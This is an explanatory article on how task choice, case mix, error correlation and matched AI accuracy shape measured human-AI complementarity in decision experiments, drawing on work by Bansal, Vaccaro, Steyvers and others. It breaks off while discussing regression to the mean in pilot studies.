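# How task choice and preset AI accuracy create or hide human-AI complementarity

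## What complementarity is and how an experiment measures it

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system together perform a task better than either does alone. For example, a radiologist and a program that detects fractures achieve it if they make fewer errors together than either makes separately. Researchers in computer science, psychology, medicine and information systems have tested for complementarity in many experiments. In most of them, the AI suggests an answer and the person, who is free to ignore the suggestion, gives the final one.

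The result matters when deciding whether to keep a person in the loop at all. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, argue from decision theory that a rational developer would deploy a human-AI team only if the team adds something to the decision. Otherwise, as Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) write in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, people "would just use the best of the two". Across the 106 experiments they pooled, the average team did better than people alone but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone.

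The literature has several names for the same idea. Bansal and colleagues write of complementary performance, and Vaccaro and colleagues of human-AI synergy. It helps to keep two words apart: complementarity for the yes-or-no property, and synergy for the size of the difference. With T for the accuracy of the team, H for the accuracy of the human alone and A for the accuracy of the AI alone,

synergy = T − max(H, A)

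where max(H, A) is the larger of the two. H and A are the partners' standalone accuracies, the share of cases each gets right without the other. Positive synergy is complementarity; negative synergy is a loss. Augmentation is the weaker condition that T exceeds H, whatever the AI would have achieved by itself. Suppose a person scores 70%, the AI 85% and the team 80%. The AI has augmented the person by 10 points, yet synergy is −5, and anyone free to let the AI decide alone would get more right answers that way.

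The formula also works for measures other than accuracy. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) applies it to errors, where the team's average error must be strictly smaller than either partner's. To compare experiments that use different measures, Vaccaro and colleagues convert each difference into Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of their standard deviation.

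Complementarity is still a narrow measure. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that it is purely relative, so a team that gets 40% of cases right shows complementarity if each partner alone gets 35%. An overall gain can hide a loss in some subgroup of cases. The formula also leaves out the time and effort that the gain required. And because the calculation requires the right answers, people can't use it while making a decision to tell whether they should follow the AI in that case.

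### How a typical experiment runs

Experimenters start with a set of cases whose right answers they already know from records, laboratory confirmation or expert consensus. In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, the cases were 50 beer reviews, and the task was to say whether each was positive or negative. The case mix of a set is its proportions of easy and hard cases, of positive and negative cases, and of cases the AI gets wrong.

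Next they recruit participants and measure how well these people do alone. The participants are very often crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks through an online platform. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used lay people or crowdworkers. There are two common ways to measure H. One is to have a group of participants work through the cases without any AI. The other is to have each participant give a first answer, then see the advice and choose whether to revise. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used this two-step procedure and four showed the advice together with the case (some did both).

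Researchers also need the first answer to tell whether a participant whose final answer matches the AI's took the advice or had already reached the same conclusion. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that researchers can use the independent predictions of the human and the AI to calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would have done by combining them, then compare the real team with that benchmark. Asking for an answer before showing the advice makes the experiment less realistic, since people at work may look at the advice before they have formed any view.

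Scoring the AI alone is usually easy. The experimenters run the model on the same cases and count its right answers. Some studies have no model and use simulated AI, also called Wizard of Oz, in which the experimenters write or script the advice and so set A themselves. Seven of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed worked this way. The staging can be elaborate. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decisions, participants believed that an autonomous system was analysing the same material, while a hidden assistant played prerecorded messages in a robotic voice, in a fixed sequence. The researchers told participants the truth afterwards.

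Then people decide with the AI's advice, and their final answers give T. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants gave consent, went through a tutorial, answered a short quiz on the rules and did three practice tasks with immediate feedback. They then did the 50 tasks that counted and filled in a questionnaire. Many studies are simpler. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues reviewed the 74 papers behind the pooled analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They found that the typical study consisted of one session of about 30 cases, without practice and without telling participants the right answers.

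*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a study in which people and language models manage stock, illustrates the usual way to calculate complementarity. The researchers average the team's scores over participants, do the same for the human-only scores, and subtract the higher of the human-only and AI-only figures from the team's average. They then recompute the difference on many random resamples of the participants to check that it does not depend on who happened to take part. Vaccaro and colleagues note that much of the work measuring performance with generative AI reports scores for the human and the team but not for the AI alone. Without the AI-only score, one can compute augmentation but not complementarity.

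### Four kinds of case

T, H and A are averages, and averages conceal the thing that makes synergy possible, which is that the two partners fail on different cases. Sorting the cases by who gets them right alone brings it out. Take 100 cases that fall as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 70 | 14 |
| **Human wrong** | 14 | 2 |

Both partners are right on the same 70 cases, and each is right on another 14 that the other gets wrong, so each scores 84 alone. Exactly one of them is right on 28 cases, and on the other 72 they are both right or both wrong.

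Assume for the moment that the team leaves alone every case on which the partners agree. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call this condition Agreement. The team then keeps the 70 shared successes and the 2 shared failures, and everything turns on the 28 disagreements. If it settles 20 of them in favour of the partner who is right, it scores 70 + 20 = 90, and synergy is 90 − 84 = +6. The share of disagreements that the team settles correctly is its resolution rate, here 20/28 or about 71%. (The same quantity appears in *More Isn't Always Better* as "accuracy with initial disagreement".)

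In general, under the same assumption,

synergy = resolution rate × number of disagreements − size of the larger disagreement cell

In the example this is 5/7 × 28 − 14 = 6. The team can gain at most 14 points, the size of the smaller disagreement cell, however well it uses advice. It would reach that maximum by settling every disagreement correctly. To avoid a loss, it has to settle at least 14 of the 28 correctly, which a coin toss would achieve on average. When one disagreement cell is larger than the other, the team has to settle more than half of the disagreements correctly to avoid a loss.

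Campagner and colleagues do the same arithmetic by counting corrections. Suppose the 20 successes divide evenly, so that the person rightly overrules the AI 10 times and rightly gives way to it 10 times. In 4 of the 8 failures, the person then overrules a correct AI, and in the other 4 the person gives up a correct answer. The team's gain over the AI is the number of wrong AI answers the person overruled minus the number of correct ones, 10 − 4 = 6. Its gain over the human is the number of times the person rightly gave way minus the number of correct answers the person gave up, also 10 − 4 = 6. Campagner and colleagues prove that under Agreement a team shows synergy exactly when both differences are positive.

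Real teams do not always follow Agreement, since a person may change their first answer even after the AI confirms it, for better or worse. When a question has more than two possible answers, the partners can also both be wrong in different ways. Hemmer and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no cancer. By comparing what each noticed, they may reach the correct diagnosis, a benign tumour. In a second example, with 25 cases, the AI gets 12 right, the human gets 10 right, and both get 5 wrong. The team adopts 3 correct answers from the human, solves 3 of the 5 cases that both got wrong, and makes errors on 2 that the AI had right. It ends with 16 correct, a synergy of 4 cases, and only part of that comes from picking the better of two existing answers. Such joint discoveries are less likely when the question is yes-or-no and the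 AI gives advice without explanation, so the simpler arithmetic is a fair first approximation there.

### How the sizes of the cells change the result

In the formula for synergy, only the resolution rate describes how well people use advice. The other terms depend on the cases, the people's own ability and the AI. An experimenter can therefore change the result without changing the team's skill at settling disagreements. In every row of the following table, the team settles five out of seven disagreements correctly and keeps the answer whenever the person and the AI agree.

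| Set of 100 cases | Both right | Only human right | Only AI right | Both wrong | H | A | T | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 70 | 14 | 14 | 2 | 84 | 84 | 90 | +6 |
| Errors overlap more | 77 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 84 | 84 | 87 | +3 |
| More easy cases | 85 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 92 | 92 | 95 | +3 |
| More disputed cases | 42 | 28 | 28 | 2 | 70 | 70 | 82 | +12 |
| AI stronger than human | 70 | 7 | 21 | 2 | 77 | 91 | 90 | −1 |

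The first two rows have identical standalone accuracies. The counts in the first row are close to what two partners with 84% accuracy would produce if their errors were unrelated. In the second row, the partners tend to make errors on the same cases, and the synergy is half as large. If they erred on exactly the same 16 cases, they would have no disagreements to settle and so nothing to gain. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also concludes, from a formal analysis, that accuracy alone does not guarantee a gain, because the gain depends heavily on how human and model errors correlate. A report that gives only H and A therefore doesn't give readers enough information to judge how much synergy was possible.

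The set with the most disputed cases has the largest synergy and the lowest team accuracy. The team scores 90 in both the first and last rows. In the last row, that score is 13 points above the human, a larger augmentation than in the first row, but 1 point below the AI.

Holding the resolution rate fixed is a simplification, and it probably understates how much the design matters. The rate combines two habits, keeping one's own answer when it is right (relative self-reliance) and adopting the AI's answer when that is right (relative AI reliance). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and other studies measure them separately. For example, a stubborn participant might keep 13 of her 14 correct answers but adopt only 7 of the AI's 14 correct suggestions, while a compliant participant keeps 7 and adopts 13. On the first set of cases, both settle 20 of 28 disagreements correctly and show a synergy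 of +6. On the last set, where the AI is right in three out of four disagreements, the same habits give the stubborn participant a synergy of −4 and the compliant one +2.

Berger and colleagues note that such choices together determine which region of all possible experiments the data come from, and so what conclusions researchers draw. The experimenter's aim determines whether the team has to beat the human or the better of the two partners. The task largely determines the accuracy gap, which is the difference between the AI's and the human's standalone accuracy, and therefore which disagreement cell is larger. Experimenters who script the AI's advice can set its accuracy directly and choose which cases it gets wrong. Selecting the cases that participants see changes the case mix and can fill or empty any of the four cells. Crowdworkers on a simplified task will often get different cases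 right than professionals at work would, which changes both H and the overlap of errors. Outcome feedback, which tells participants the correct answer after a case or a block of cases, mainly affects the resolution rate, because it lets people learn when the AI is reliable. A longer study gives them more time to learn this, but also more time to grow careless about checking.

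## Deciding what the experiment is meant to show

Researchers use experiments on human-AI teams to support three kinds of claim. A possibility claim is that complementarity can occur under stated conditions, for example that people and a text classifier together can sort beer reviews better than either can alone. A comparison claim is that one form of AI advice leads to better team decisions than another, such as advice with reasons rather than advice without. A deployment claim is about a real setting, with its own cases, people and routines, for example that doctors in a particular emergency department, using a particular program, will read more X-rays correctly than the program would alone. This is complementarity if the program is more accurate than the doctors.

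An invented task or a scripted AI can invalidate one of these claims without harming another. The concern is external validity, which is how far a result holds for people, cases and settings other than those studied. Psychologists argued over how much external validity an experiment needs long before anyone studied AI advice, and their arguments apply here almost unchanged.

### What an artificial experiment can show

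In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook defended experiments that resemble nothing outside the laboratory. He argued that critics who fault an experiment for failing to generalize often mistake its purpose. The researcher may be testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in a particular laboratory situation, rather than trying to predict the real world. Mook added that an artificial finding can also be interesting because it shows what can occur, even if it rarely does. Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1982), in *The Concept of External Validity*, similarly argued that theory in consumer research does not progress by maximizing external validity in any single study.

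An experiment can test a theory, for example that people can correct an AI whenever they have information it lacks. The experimenter could invent cases, hide part of each one from the AI and show the whole case to crowdworkers. No workplace looks like this, but if the team does no better than the AI alone, the theory has failed under conditions where it should have held. If the team does better than both the AI alone and the people alone, complementarity is possible under those conditions.

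An experiment meant to show only that synergy is possible can use invented cases, scripted advice, participants who would never do the job, or an AI tuned to match their accuracy, without weakening its claim. It fails if the synergy is spurious, which can happen when the experimenter scores the AI on different cases from the team, gives the team practice that the people working alone did not get, or tries 20 conditions and reports only the one with a gain.

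Mook added that artificiality can sometimes strengthen a generalization. This requires knowing whether the artificial conditions make the result more or less likely. When a person and an AI are equally accurate, choosing between their answers by coin toss would match the accuracy of either alone. A loss in that case is therefore stronger evidence that people use advice poorly than the same loss with a much more accurate AI. A gain is more impressive if the conditions made it harder to achieve.

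Showing that something can happen does not show how often it happens. *Visions of rationality* (Chase and colleagues, 1998) notes that vision scientists do not infer from the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal, that people are generally poor at judging length. Many researchers on judgement drew that kind of conclusion from problems they had selected themselves. Readers of human-AI experiments can make the same mistake if they treat a striking gain or loss as typical.

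### Comparing two forms of advice

To test a comparison claim, the experimenter randomly assigns participants to the forms of advice and keeps everything else the same. Many artificial features then matter less, because they affect both groups alike. If crowdworkers are 10 points less accurate than professionals with either form of advice, the difference between the forms is unaffected. Surface realism may not matter much either. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), a defence of laboratory research on aggression, argues that results carry over according to the meaning participants give the setting and their own actions. On that view, a plain screen is acceptable, but results may not carry over if participants treat the AI's advice as a puzzle set by the experimenter.

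Design choices ruin the comparison when they change the effect of one form of advice more than the other's. Some are plain mistakes, such as giving extra training to the group that sees reasons, but others are easy to overlook. Suppose that advice without reasons makes people behave like the stubborn participant in the previous section, and advice with reasons makes them behave like the compliant one. The next table gives the synergy on 100 cases, where both partners are right on 70 and both are wrong on 2.

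| Who is right in the 28 disagreements | Advice without reasons | Advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Human in 14, AI in 14 | +6 | +6 |
| Human in 7, AI in 21 | −4 | +2 |
| Human in 21, AI in 7 | +2 | −4 |

The reasons make no difference, help or do harm, depending on the accuracy gap. The three experiments could find these different effects even if each were flawless, with random assignment and thousands of participants. A researcher who wants to recommend one form of advice therefore needs to test it at the accuracy gap of the setting where people will use it, or at several gaps.

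### Why a claim about a workplace needs sampled cases

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist trained in Vienna, made the opposing case in the 1940s and 1950s. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) review his argument and what became of it in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*. Brunswik held that people's judgement is adapted to the environments they live in, where they infer what they cannot see from cues that are only partly reliable. For instance, a judge deciding on bail has to guess whether a defendant will abscond from cues such as age, offence and community ties. In real cases these cues are correlated. An experimenter who combines every age with every offence and every kind of residence removes those correlations and may create defendants who could not exist, so participants' habits of judgement no longer apply.

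His remedy was representative design, in which researchers sample cases from the environment they want to draw conclusions about. He accused his colleagues of a double standard because they sampled people carefully but generalized freely from whatever cases they had picked. In his 1944 study, an experimenter followed a student through her day for four weeks, stopping her at random moments to ask her to estimate the size of the object in front of her, and collected 180 situations.

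The best evidence that such sampling matters comes from research on overconfidence, in which participants answer questions such as which of two cities has more inhabitants and rate how sure they are. In a 1991 experiment described by Dhami and colleagues, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues compared a selected set of questions with a set drawn at random from pairs of German cities. On the selected set, participants were right 52.9% of the time, with an average confidence of 66.7%. On the random set, they were right 71.7% of the time, with an average confidence of 70.8%, so the overconfidence almost disappeared. A later review of 130 data sets found the same pattern, even after accounting for question difficulty.

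Among the 50 largest American cities, a city with one of the world's busiest airports is the larger of two about 60% of the time. People who rely on this cue and say they are 60% sure are well calibrated on random pairs. If the experimenter picks many pairs like Atlanta and Baltimore, where the city with the busy airport is the smaller one, the same people look overconfident. The same explanation applies to AI advice, because an AI's suggestion is also a cue. A doctor who has learned at work that the program is right nine times in ten, and follows it accordingly, will look gullible on a set of cases where it is wrong half the time.

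The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared how people weigh information on representative and artificial cases, and six of them reported differences. In one of those six, livestock experts appeared to use at least nine features to rate pigs from written descriptions that combined the features artificially, but fewer than three to rate them from photographs. Sampling seems to make little difference in research on perception. So results from unrepresentative cases are not always misleading, but researchers seldom know in advance whether theirs will be.

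There are also practical objections, many of which Brunswik conceded. Sampling real situations is slow, and someone has to define the population to sample from. His student Kenneth Hammond suggested building cases that keep the statistical properties of real ones, including how often each value occurs and which values go together. Few researchers did so. Dhami and colleagues looked at 42 studies in which Brunswik's followers used invented cases, and 33 of them combined the cues mechanically in the way Brunswik had criticized.

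I think a deployment claim must meet Brunswik's demand, which extends to the people, the AI and the workflow. Researchers can safely use last year's X-rays instead of today's and remove the patients' names, as long as doctors read them as they would at work. But replacing the doctors with students, the AI with a script, or the usual mix of patients with memorable cases invalidates the claim. Even a good result holds only for a limited time. Ferrario and colleagues propose treating past complementarity as a track record, one piece of evidence that a given team is reliable on a given task with a fixed way of working. They add that researchers know little about how well such a record holds up once developers update the AI or the people learn.

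Sampling cases also changes the statistics. The usual resampling of participants doesn't show whether the result depends on the 50 cases everyone saw. Herbert Clark raised this problem in 1973 about language experiments that tested a handful of words and drew conclusions about language in general. According to Dhami and colleagues, he proposed drawing the words at random and using statistics that treat them as a sample. For a human-AI experiment, this means accounting for uncertainty from the cases as well as from the participants.

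### Sampling whole experiments

Combining many experiments raises a problem that neither Mook's argument nor Brunswik's solves. Suppose one study finds that reasons help crowdworkers judge reviews, and another finds that reasons harm doctors' diagnoses. The studies differ in task, people, accuracy gap and length, so nobody can tell which difference is responsible. Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* that this is normal in the social and behavioural sciences. Researchers test theories one experiment at a time and expect the publishing process to combine the findings, but Almaatouq and colleagues think it does this inefficiently at best and not at all at worst. Berger and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled to ask whether outcome feedback raises synergy. They found that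 none of the studies had varied feedback, so they could only compare studies that gave it with studies that did not, and these differ in other ways too.

Almaatouq and colleagues propose integrative experiment design. Researchers first list the dimensions along which experiments on a question can differ. They then sample from the possible combinations and run those experiments in a common format so that the results are comparable. With three accuracy gaps, two forms of advice, two groups of participants, and feedback or none, there are 24 possible experiments. Running even half would show whether the effect of reasons depends on the gap, as it did in the table above.

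Critics replied alongside the article. Sebastian Musslick and co-authors warn that the method risks being "prematurely exploitative", because it can hold back the search for new kinds of experiment. This is a fair worry for human-AI research, because a design space built around an AI that suggests and a person who decides would leave out teams that divide the cases between them. Holleman, Dhami and colleagues, in *Representative design*, put forward Brunswik's method as the realistic alternative. A grid of designs can repeat the fault he found in mechanically combined cues, since some of its cells may match no real workplace. That matters little for a comparison claim, where the aim is to learn what the effect depends on, but it makes most of the grid irrelevant to a deployment claim.

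### Writing down the target before choosing a task

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) turns these concerns into a checklist for trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Its 33 guidelines cover far more than external validity. On that subject, the paper asks researchers to define the target population, describe it by expertise and experience with AI, and report how the people they recruited compare with it. Researchers should also describe the setting, state where readers should not apply the findings, and label the trial as proof of concept, efficacy, effectiveness or implementation. Before collecting data, they should write down how they expect the AI to help, how it might fail to, and how they would detect each failure. The paper treats a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task and AI version.

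The guidelines list convenience samples and short artificial tasks among the threats to external validity. Mook's argument implies that neither is an objection to a proof of concept. The guidelines also state that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. Trials of this kind compare people with and without the AI, so researchers who want to measure synergy also need the AI's score when it works alone.

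The most useful habit is to write down the target people, cases, AI and workflow before choosing a task. In the invented example below, a hospital wants to know whether its junior doctors and a fracture-detection program read wrist X-rays better together than either does alone.

| | Target | What the study needs |
|---|---|---|
| People | Junior doctors who read wrist X-rays at night | A random draw from the rota, with no volunteers or students |
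| Cases | All wrist X-rays taken at night | Every such X-ray from eight randomly chosen weeks, with right answers from follow-up of the patients |
| AI | Version 4 of the program, at the hospital's settings | The same version throughout, with its real advice and its real errors |
| Workflow | Advice appears with the image, and other patients are waiting | The same timing and similar pressure, with no first answer before the advice |
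| Comparison | The better of the program alone and the doctors alone | The program's answers on the same X-rays, and a second group of doctors without it |

The 2026 guidelines include a template for stating a finding in one sentence. The hospital can draft its sentence in advance, with blanks for the numbers: "For junior doctors reading wrist X-rays at night in this hospital over eight weeks, working with version 4 of the program changed the share of correct readings by __ percentage points (95% confidence interval __ to __), compared with the better of the program alone and the doctors alone; other hospitals, other bones and later versions require further evidence."

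The sheet rules out using a public teaching collection, because its editors chose the fractures for being instructive. If eight weeks supply too few fractures, the hospital can add more and reweight the results afterwards. If the doctors aren't asked for a first answer, the researchers cannot tell which of them took the advice. If the doctors are too busy to take part, the researchers can test students on two forms of advice, but must then replace the drafted sentence with a comparison claim. The study samples only one hospital, however many doctors and X-rays it includes.

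## Choosing tasks on which people and the AI score about the same

After writing down the target, the experimenter picks a task. Researchers who study complementarity often look for one on which people and the AI score about the same. Bansal and colleagues did this because of a pattern in earlier experiments in which the AI explained its suggestions, for example by highlighting the words that led to them.

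Several papers had reported that explanations help, because people given explained advice did better than people alone. Bansal and colleagues compared those results with the AI's own score and found that the AI alone had beaten the team every time, so the studies had shown augmentation but not complementarity. In one study, crowdworkers trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 51.1% right alone and 74.6% with help from a program that got 87.0% right by itself. In another, people predicting house prices were off by an average of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with a model's help, while the model alone was off by $200,000. Where a paper contained several experiments, Bansal and colleagues used the one in which the human and the AI scored closest, which favoured the teams.

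Bansal and colleagues suggested two reasons. The AI may have been so much more accurate than people that they also got nearly all of its failed cases wrong, and so couldn't correct its errors. Or people may have had too little information, such as how confident the AI was, to know when to doubt it. Their own experiments addressed both problems by using tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate and by showing people the AI's confidence.

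### A matched experiment in detail

Two of the three tasks were to judge whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive or negative. In pilot studies, unaided crowdworkers got 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews right. Bansal and colleagues then picked 50 unambiguous reviews for each task so that their text classifier got 42 right (84%), with equal rates of false positives and false negatives. They do not report the classifier's accuracy on the full test set, so readers can't tell how much the selection changed its score.

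The third task consisted of 20 questions, each with four possible answers, from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model scored 65% and people in the pilot scored 67%.

About 100 people took part in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others saw both along with one of several kinds of explanation. On the review tasks, participants earned five cents for each correct answer and a bonus for scoring above 90%. The AI scored 84%, so copying its answers would not earn the bonus.

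On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, a synergy of 5 points. The teams also showed complementarity on the other two tasks. Explanations did not measurably improve the teams' accuracy. On beer reviews, teams given an explanation of the predicted answer scored 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

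Bansal and colleagues concede in a footnote that unequal partners can also complement each other, since a weaker partner whose errors are independent may catch some of the stronger one's mistakes. They started with equal partners because complementarity is easier to observe between them. They argue that if explanations do not help equal partners, complementarity will be even harder to show with unequal ones.

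### How the accuracy gap raises the bar

The arithmetic from the first section shows how much easier it is. Take a task with two possible answers and an AI at least as accurate as the human. Let b be the share of cases that only the human gets right, c the share that only the AI gets right, and p the resolution rate, which is the same whichever partner is right. Assume Agreement again. The AI alone gets c of the disputed cases right and the team gets p(b + c), so the team beats the AI only if

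p > c / (b + c)

The right-hand side is also the resolution rate of a person who always follows the AI, so people produce complementarity only if they settle disagreements better than that person would.

Suppose errors are independent, meaning the AI's failure on a case does not make the human more or less likely to fail on it. If both partners score 84%, b and c are both 0.84 × 0.16, or 13.4% of cases, and p has to exceed 0.50. If the AI scores 95% instead, b falls to 4.2% and c rises to 15.2%, so p has to exceed 0.78. If people use advice equally well in both experiments, with p = 0.70, the matched team scores 89.4%, which is 5.4 points more than either partner alone. The team with the stronger AI scores 93.4%, which is 1.6 points less than the AI alone.

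Because c − b always equals the accuracy gap, A − H, the synergy is

synergy = (2p − 1) × b − (1 − p) × (A − H)

At p = 0.70, the synergy is 0.4b − 0.3(A − H). Each point by which the AI outscores the person directly lowers the synergy by 0.3 points. A more accurate AI also leaves fewer errors for the person to correct, which reduces b. If the person is 84% accurate and the two make errors independently, the synergy disappears once the AI reaches about 92%.

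The same formulas give a rough estimate of how well people used advice in the earlier studies. The next table shows these estimates for the three two-answer tasks that Bansal and colleagues list with plain accuracy figures, and for their own beer reviews. The last two columns are calculated assuming independent errors.

| Task | Human | AI | Team | Rate needed to beat the AI | Rate the team achieved |
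|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, one study | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Fake hotel reviews, another study | 60.4% | 86.3% | 74.0% | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| High or low income | 65% | 75% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | 0.54 | 0.71 |

Complementarity was easiest for the beer teams to reach, but they also settled disagreements better than the others, so matching explains only part of their success. The income study shows the effect of matching most clearly. Its team scored 2 points below the AI, with a resolution rate of 0.57. If the AI had scored only 65%, like the people, the same rate would have produced a synergy of about 3 points. The study would then have reported complementarity, even though the team's accuracy would have been about 68% instead of 73%.

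Holding p constant probably exaggerates the effect of the gap. People who notice that an AI is nearly always right may defer to it more often, which raises their resolution rate. But deference alone can only bring their accuracy up to the AI's. To do better than the AI, they have to recognize at least some of its errors.

### When both partners make the same mistakes

Errors are rarely independent. A blurred photograph or an ironic review can mislead both a person and a program. The error correlation measures this overlap. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both partners fail on exactly the same cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use it to calculate the share of cases that both get wrong. With h and a for the error rates of the human and the AI, and ρ for the error correlation,

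share both get wrong = h × a + ρ × √(h(1 − h) × a(1 − a))

Subtracting this share from the AI's error rate gives b, and subtracting it from the human's gives c. The next table shows the results for a human who scores 84% and a team that settles 70% of disagreements correctly.

| AI accuracy | Error correlation | Only human right (b) | Only AI right (c) | Rate needed | Synergy at p = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
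| 84% | 0 | 13.4% | 13.4% | 0.50 | +5.4 |
| 84% | 0.3 | 9.4% | 9.4% | 0.50 | +3.8 |
| 90% | 0 | 8.4% | 14.4% | 0.63 | +1.6 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 5.1% | 11.1% | 0.69 | +0.2 |
| 95% | 0 | 4.2% | 15.2% | 0.78 | −1.6 |
| 95% | 0.3 | 1.8% | 12.8% | 0.88 | −2.6 |

For equal partners, correlated errors shrink the possible gain, but the rate of correct picks the team must exceed stays at 0.50. For unequal partners, correlated errors also raise that rate. With the AI at 95%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.53, because at that point the human fails on every case the AI fails on. Picking between their answers then cannot beat the AI. If the partners never failed on the same case, the team would still need a rate above 0.76.

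Guo and colleagues go further and derive a critical error correlation, above which no rule that uses only the two answers and the partners' confidence can produce complementarity. For equally accurate partners, they say this value roughly equals their accuracy, so two partners at 80% would need a correlation below 0.8. But they also state that the formula is exact only when both partners are close to guessing. At 80% accuracy, the full formula gives a critical correlation of 3.2, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1. Their verbal summary is that nearly perfect partners need almost uncorrelated errors, but in the formula the critical value rises with accuracy. The formula is therefore not a reliable basis for ruling out a task.

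Their data do support the general point that overlap reduces gains. They analysed 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier, using a formula to combine each pair's answers. Pairs below the critical correlation scored on average 4.2 points higher than the better partner alone, while pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes as each other but different ones from people. In other domains, the overlap between human and AI errors varies even between similar tasks. Bansal and colleagues matched human and AI accuracy on both kinds of review, but assistance raised accuracy on book reviews by only 2.2% relative to unaided people. They attribute this to a stronger correlation between human and AI errors. There were few book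 reviews that the AI got right and many people got wrong. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants on this task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the LSAT questions.

A pilot study should therefore count all four kinds of case. The gain from combining the partners also depends on the accuracy at which they match. If their errors are independent and p is 0.70, partners who both score 65% gain 9.1 points, while partners who both score 95% gain 1.9. Researchers who look for a task with visible synergy will therefore tend to choose one that both partners do badly.

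### Four ways to close the gap

The most natural way to match the accuracies of people and the AI is to pick another task. Both keep their real abilities, and nobody interferes with the cases. But the result then describes tasks on which the two happen to be equal, and the task the researcher cares about may not be one of them. Bansal and colleagues were motivated by medical diagnosis and predictions of reoffending, but they used tasks based on reviews and test questions because crowdworkers can do them with little training. A match also holds only for a particular model, so someone who repeats the LSAT experiment with a stronger one has to find harder questions or accept a gap.

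Picking cases changes how often the model fails without changing the task or the model. If a classifier is 94% accurate in general and the experimenter picks a set on which it scores 84%, it is wrong on 16% of the cases instead of 6%. The model really makes these errors, but participants have far more of them to catch than users would, which raises b and with it the possible synergy.

A third method is to degrade the material. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) distorted each of 1,200 photographs of objects and animals with four levels of visual noise. They had 145 people sort the resulting images into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Noise lowers the accuracy of both people and the AI, but not necessarily by the same amount, so different noise levels can produce different gaps between them. The method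 suits research on perception. It is less informative about workplaces, where cases are usually hard for other reasons, such as a rare disease or a missing document. Heavy noise can also destroy the information that people and the AI need, so that both fail on the same images.

Experimenters can also weaken the model. Steyvers and colleagues took five image classifiers of different quality and retrained each on noisy images to four degrees, from no retraining to ten passes through the data. Some of the classifiers were worse than people, and others were better on the noisiest images. Unlike scripted advice, a weakened model makes real errors, but they may differ from those of the model that people would use. For example, if a fully trained model fails mainly on unusual cases and a half-trained version also fails on ordinary ones, people will find the half-trained model easier to correct.

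Steyvers and colleagues made 320 comparisons across noise levels, degrees of retraining and pairs of classifiers. They used a statistical model to combine each person's answer and confidence with a classifier's output, and tested whether this mixed pair beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. It did so only within a fairly narrow band where human and machine accuracy were similar. The estimated correlation in underlying confidence was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. The band would be wider if human and machine judgements were uncorrelated, but it would still have limits.

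Real teams show complementarity over a different range from this band, for two reasons with opposite effects. Steyvers and colleagues used a stricter test than beating the better single partner, because a pair of people usually does better than one person. The band for ordinary complementarity should therefore be wider. But their participants never saw the AI's answer. The researchers used a formula to weigh the two judgements, and people who have to weigh them themselves may do it worse, which would make the band narrower.

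Their design shows where the gain begins and ends, which a single matched experiment can't do. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) also used models whose accuracy ranged from below human level to above it. An experiment with live participants could do the same with three or four versions of a model and report synergy at each gap between human and model accuracy.

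Developers who want a useful AI partner may do better to focus on the cases people often get wrong than to match people's overall score. In one task in *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020), over 68% of human errors fell in a region that held 10% of the cases. Training the model to take the human's answers into account cut its error rate in that region from 29% to zero, but it made more errors in a region where people were almost always right. Such a model can be a better partner than one that is more accurate on its own.

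### Why a match in the pilot may not last

All these methods rely on measured scores, and small pilots measure human accuracy poorly. A researcher who tries many tasks and keeps one where people scored the same as the AI has chosen it partly because of luck. Because of regression to the mean, new participants in the main study will tend to score closer to the average of all the tasks tried.

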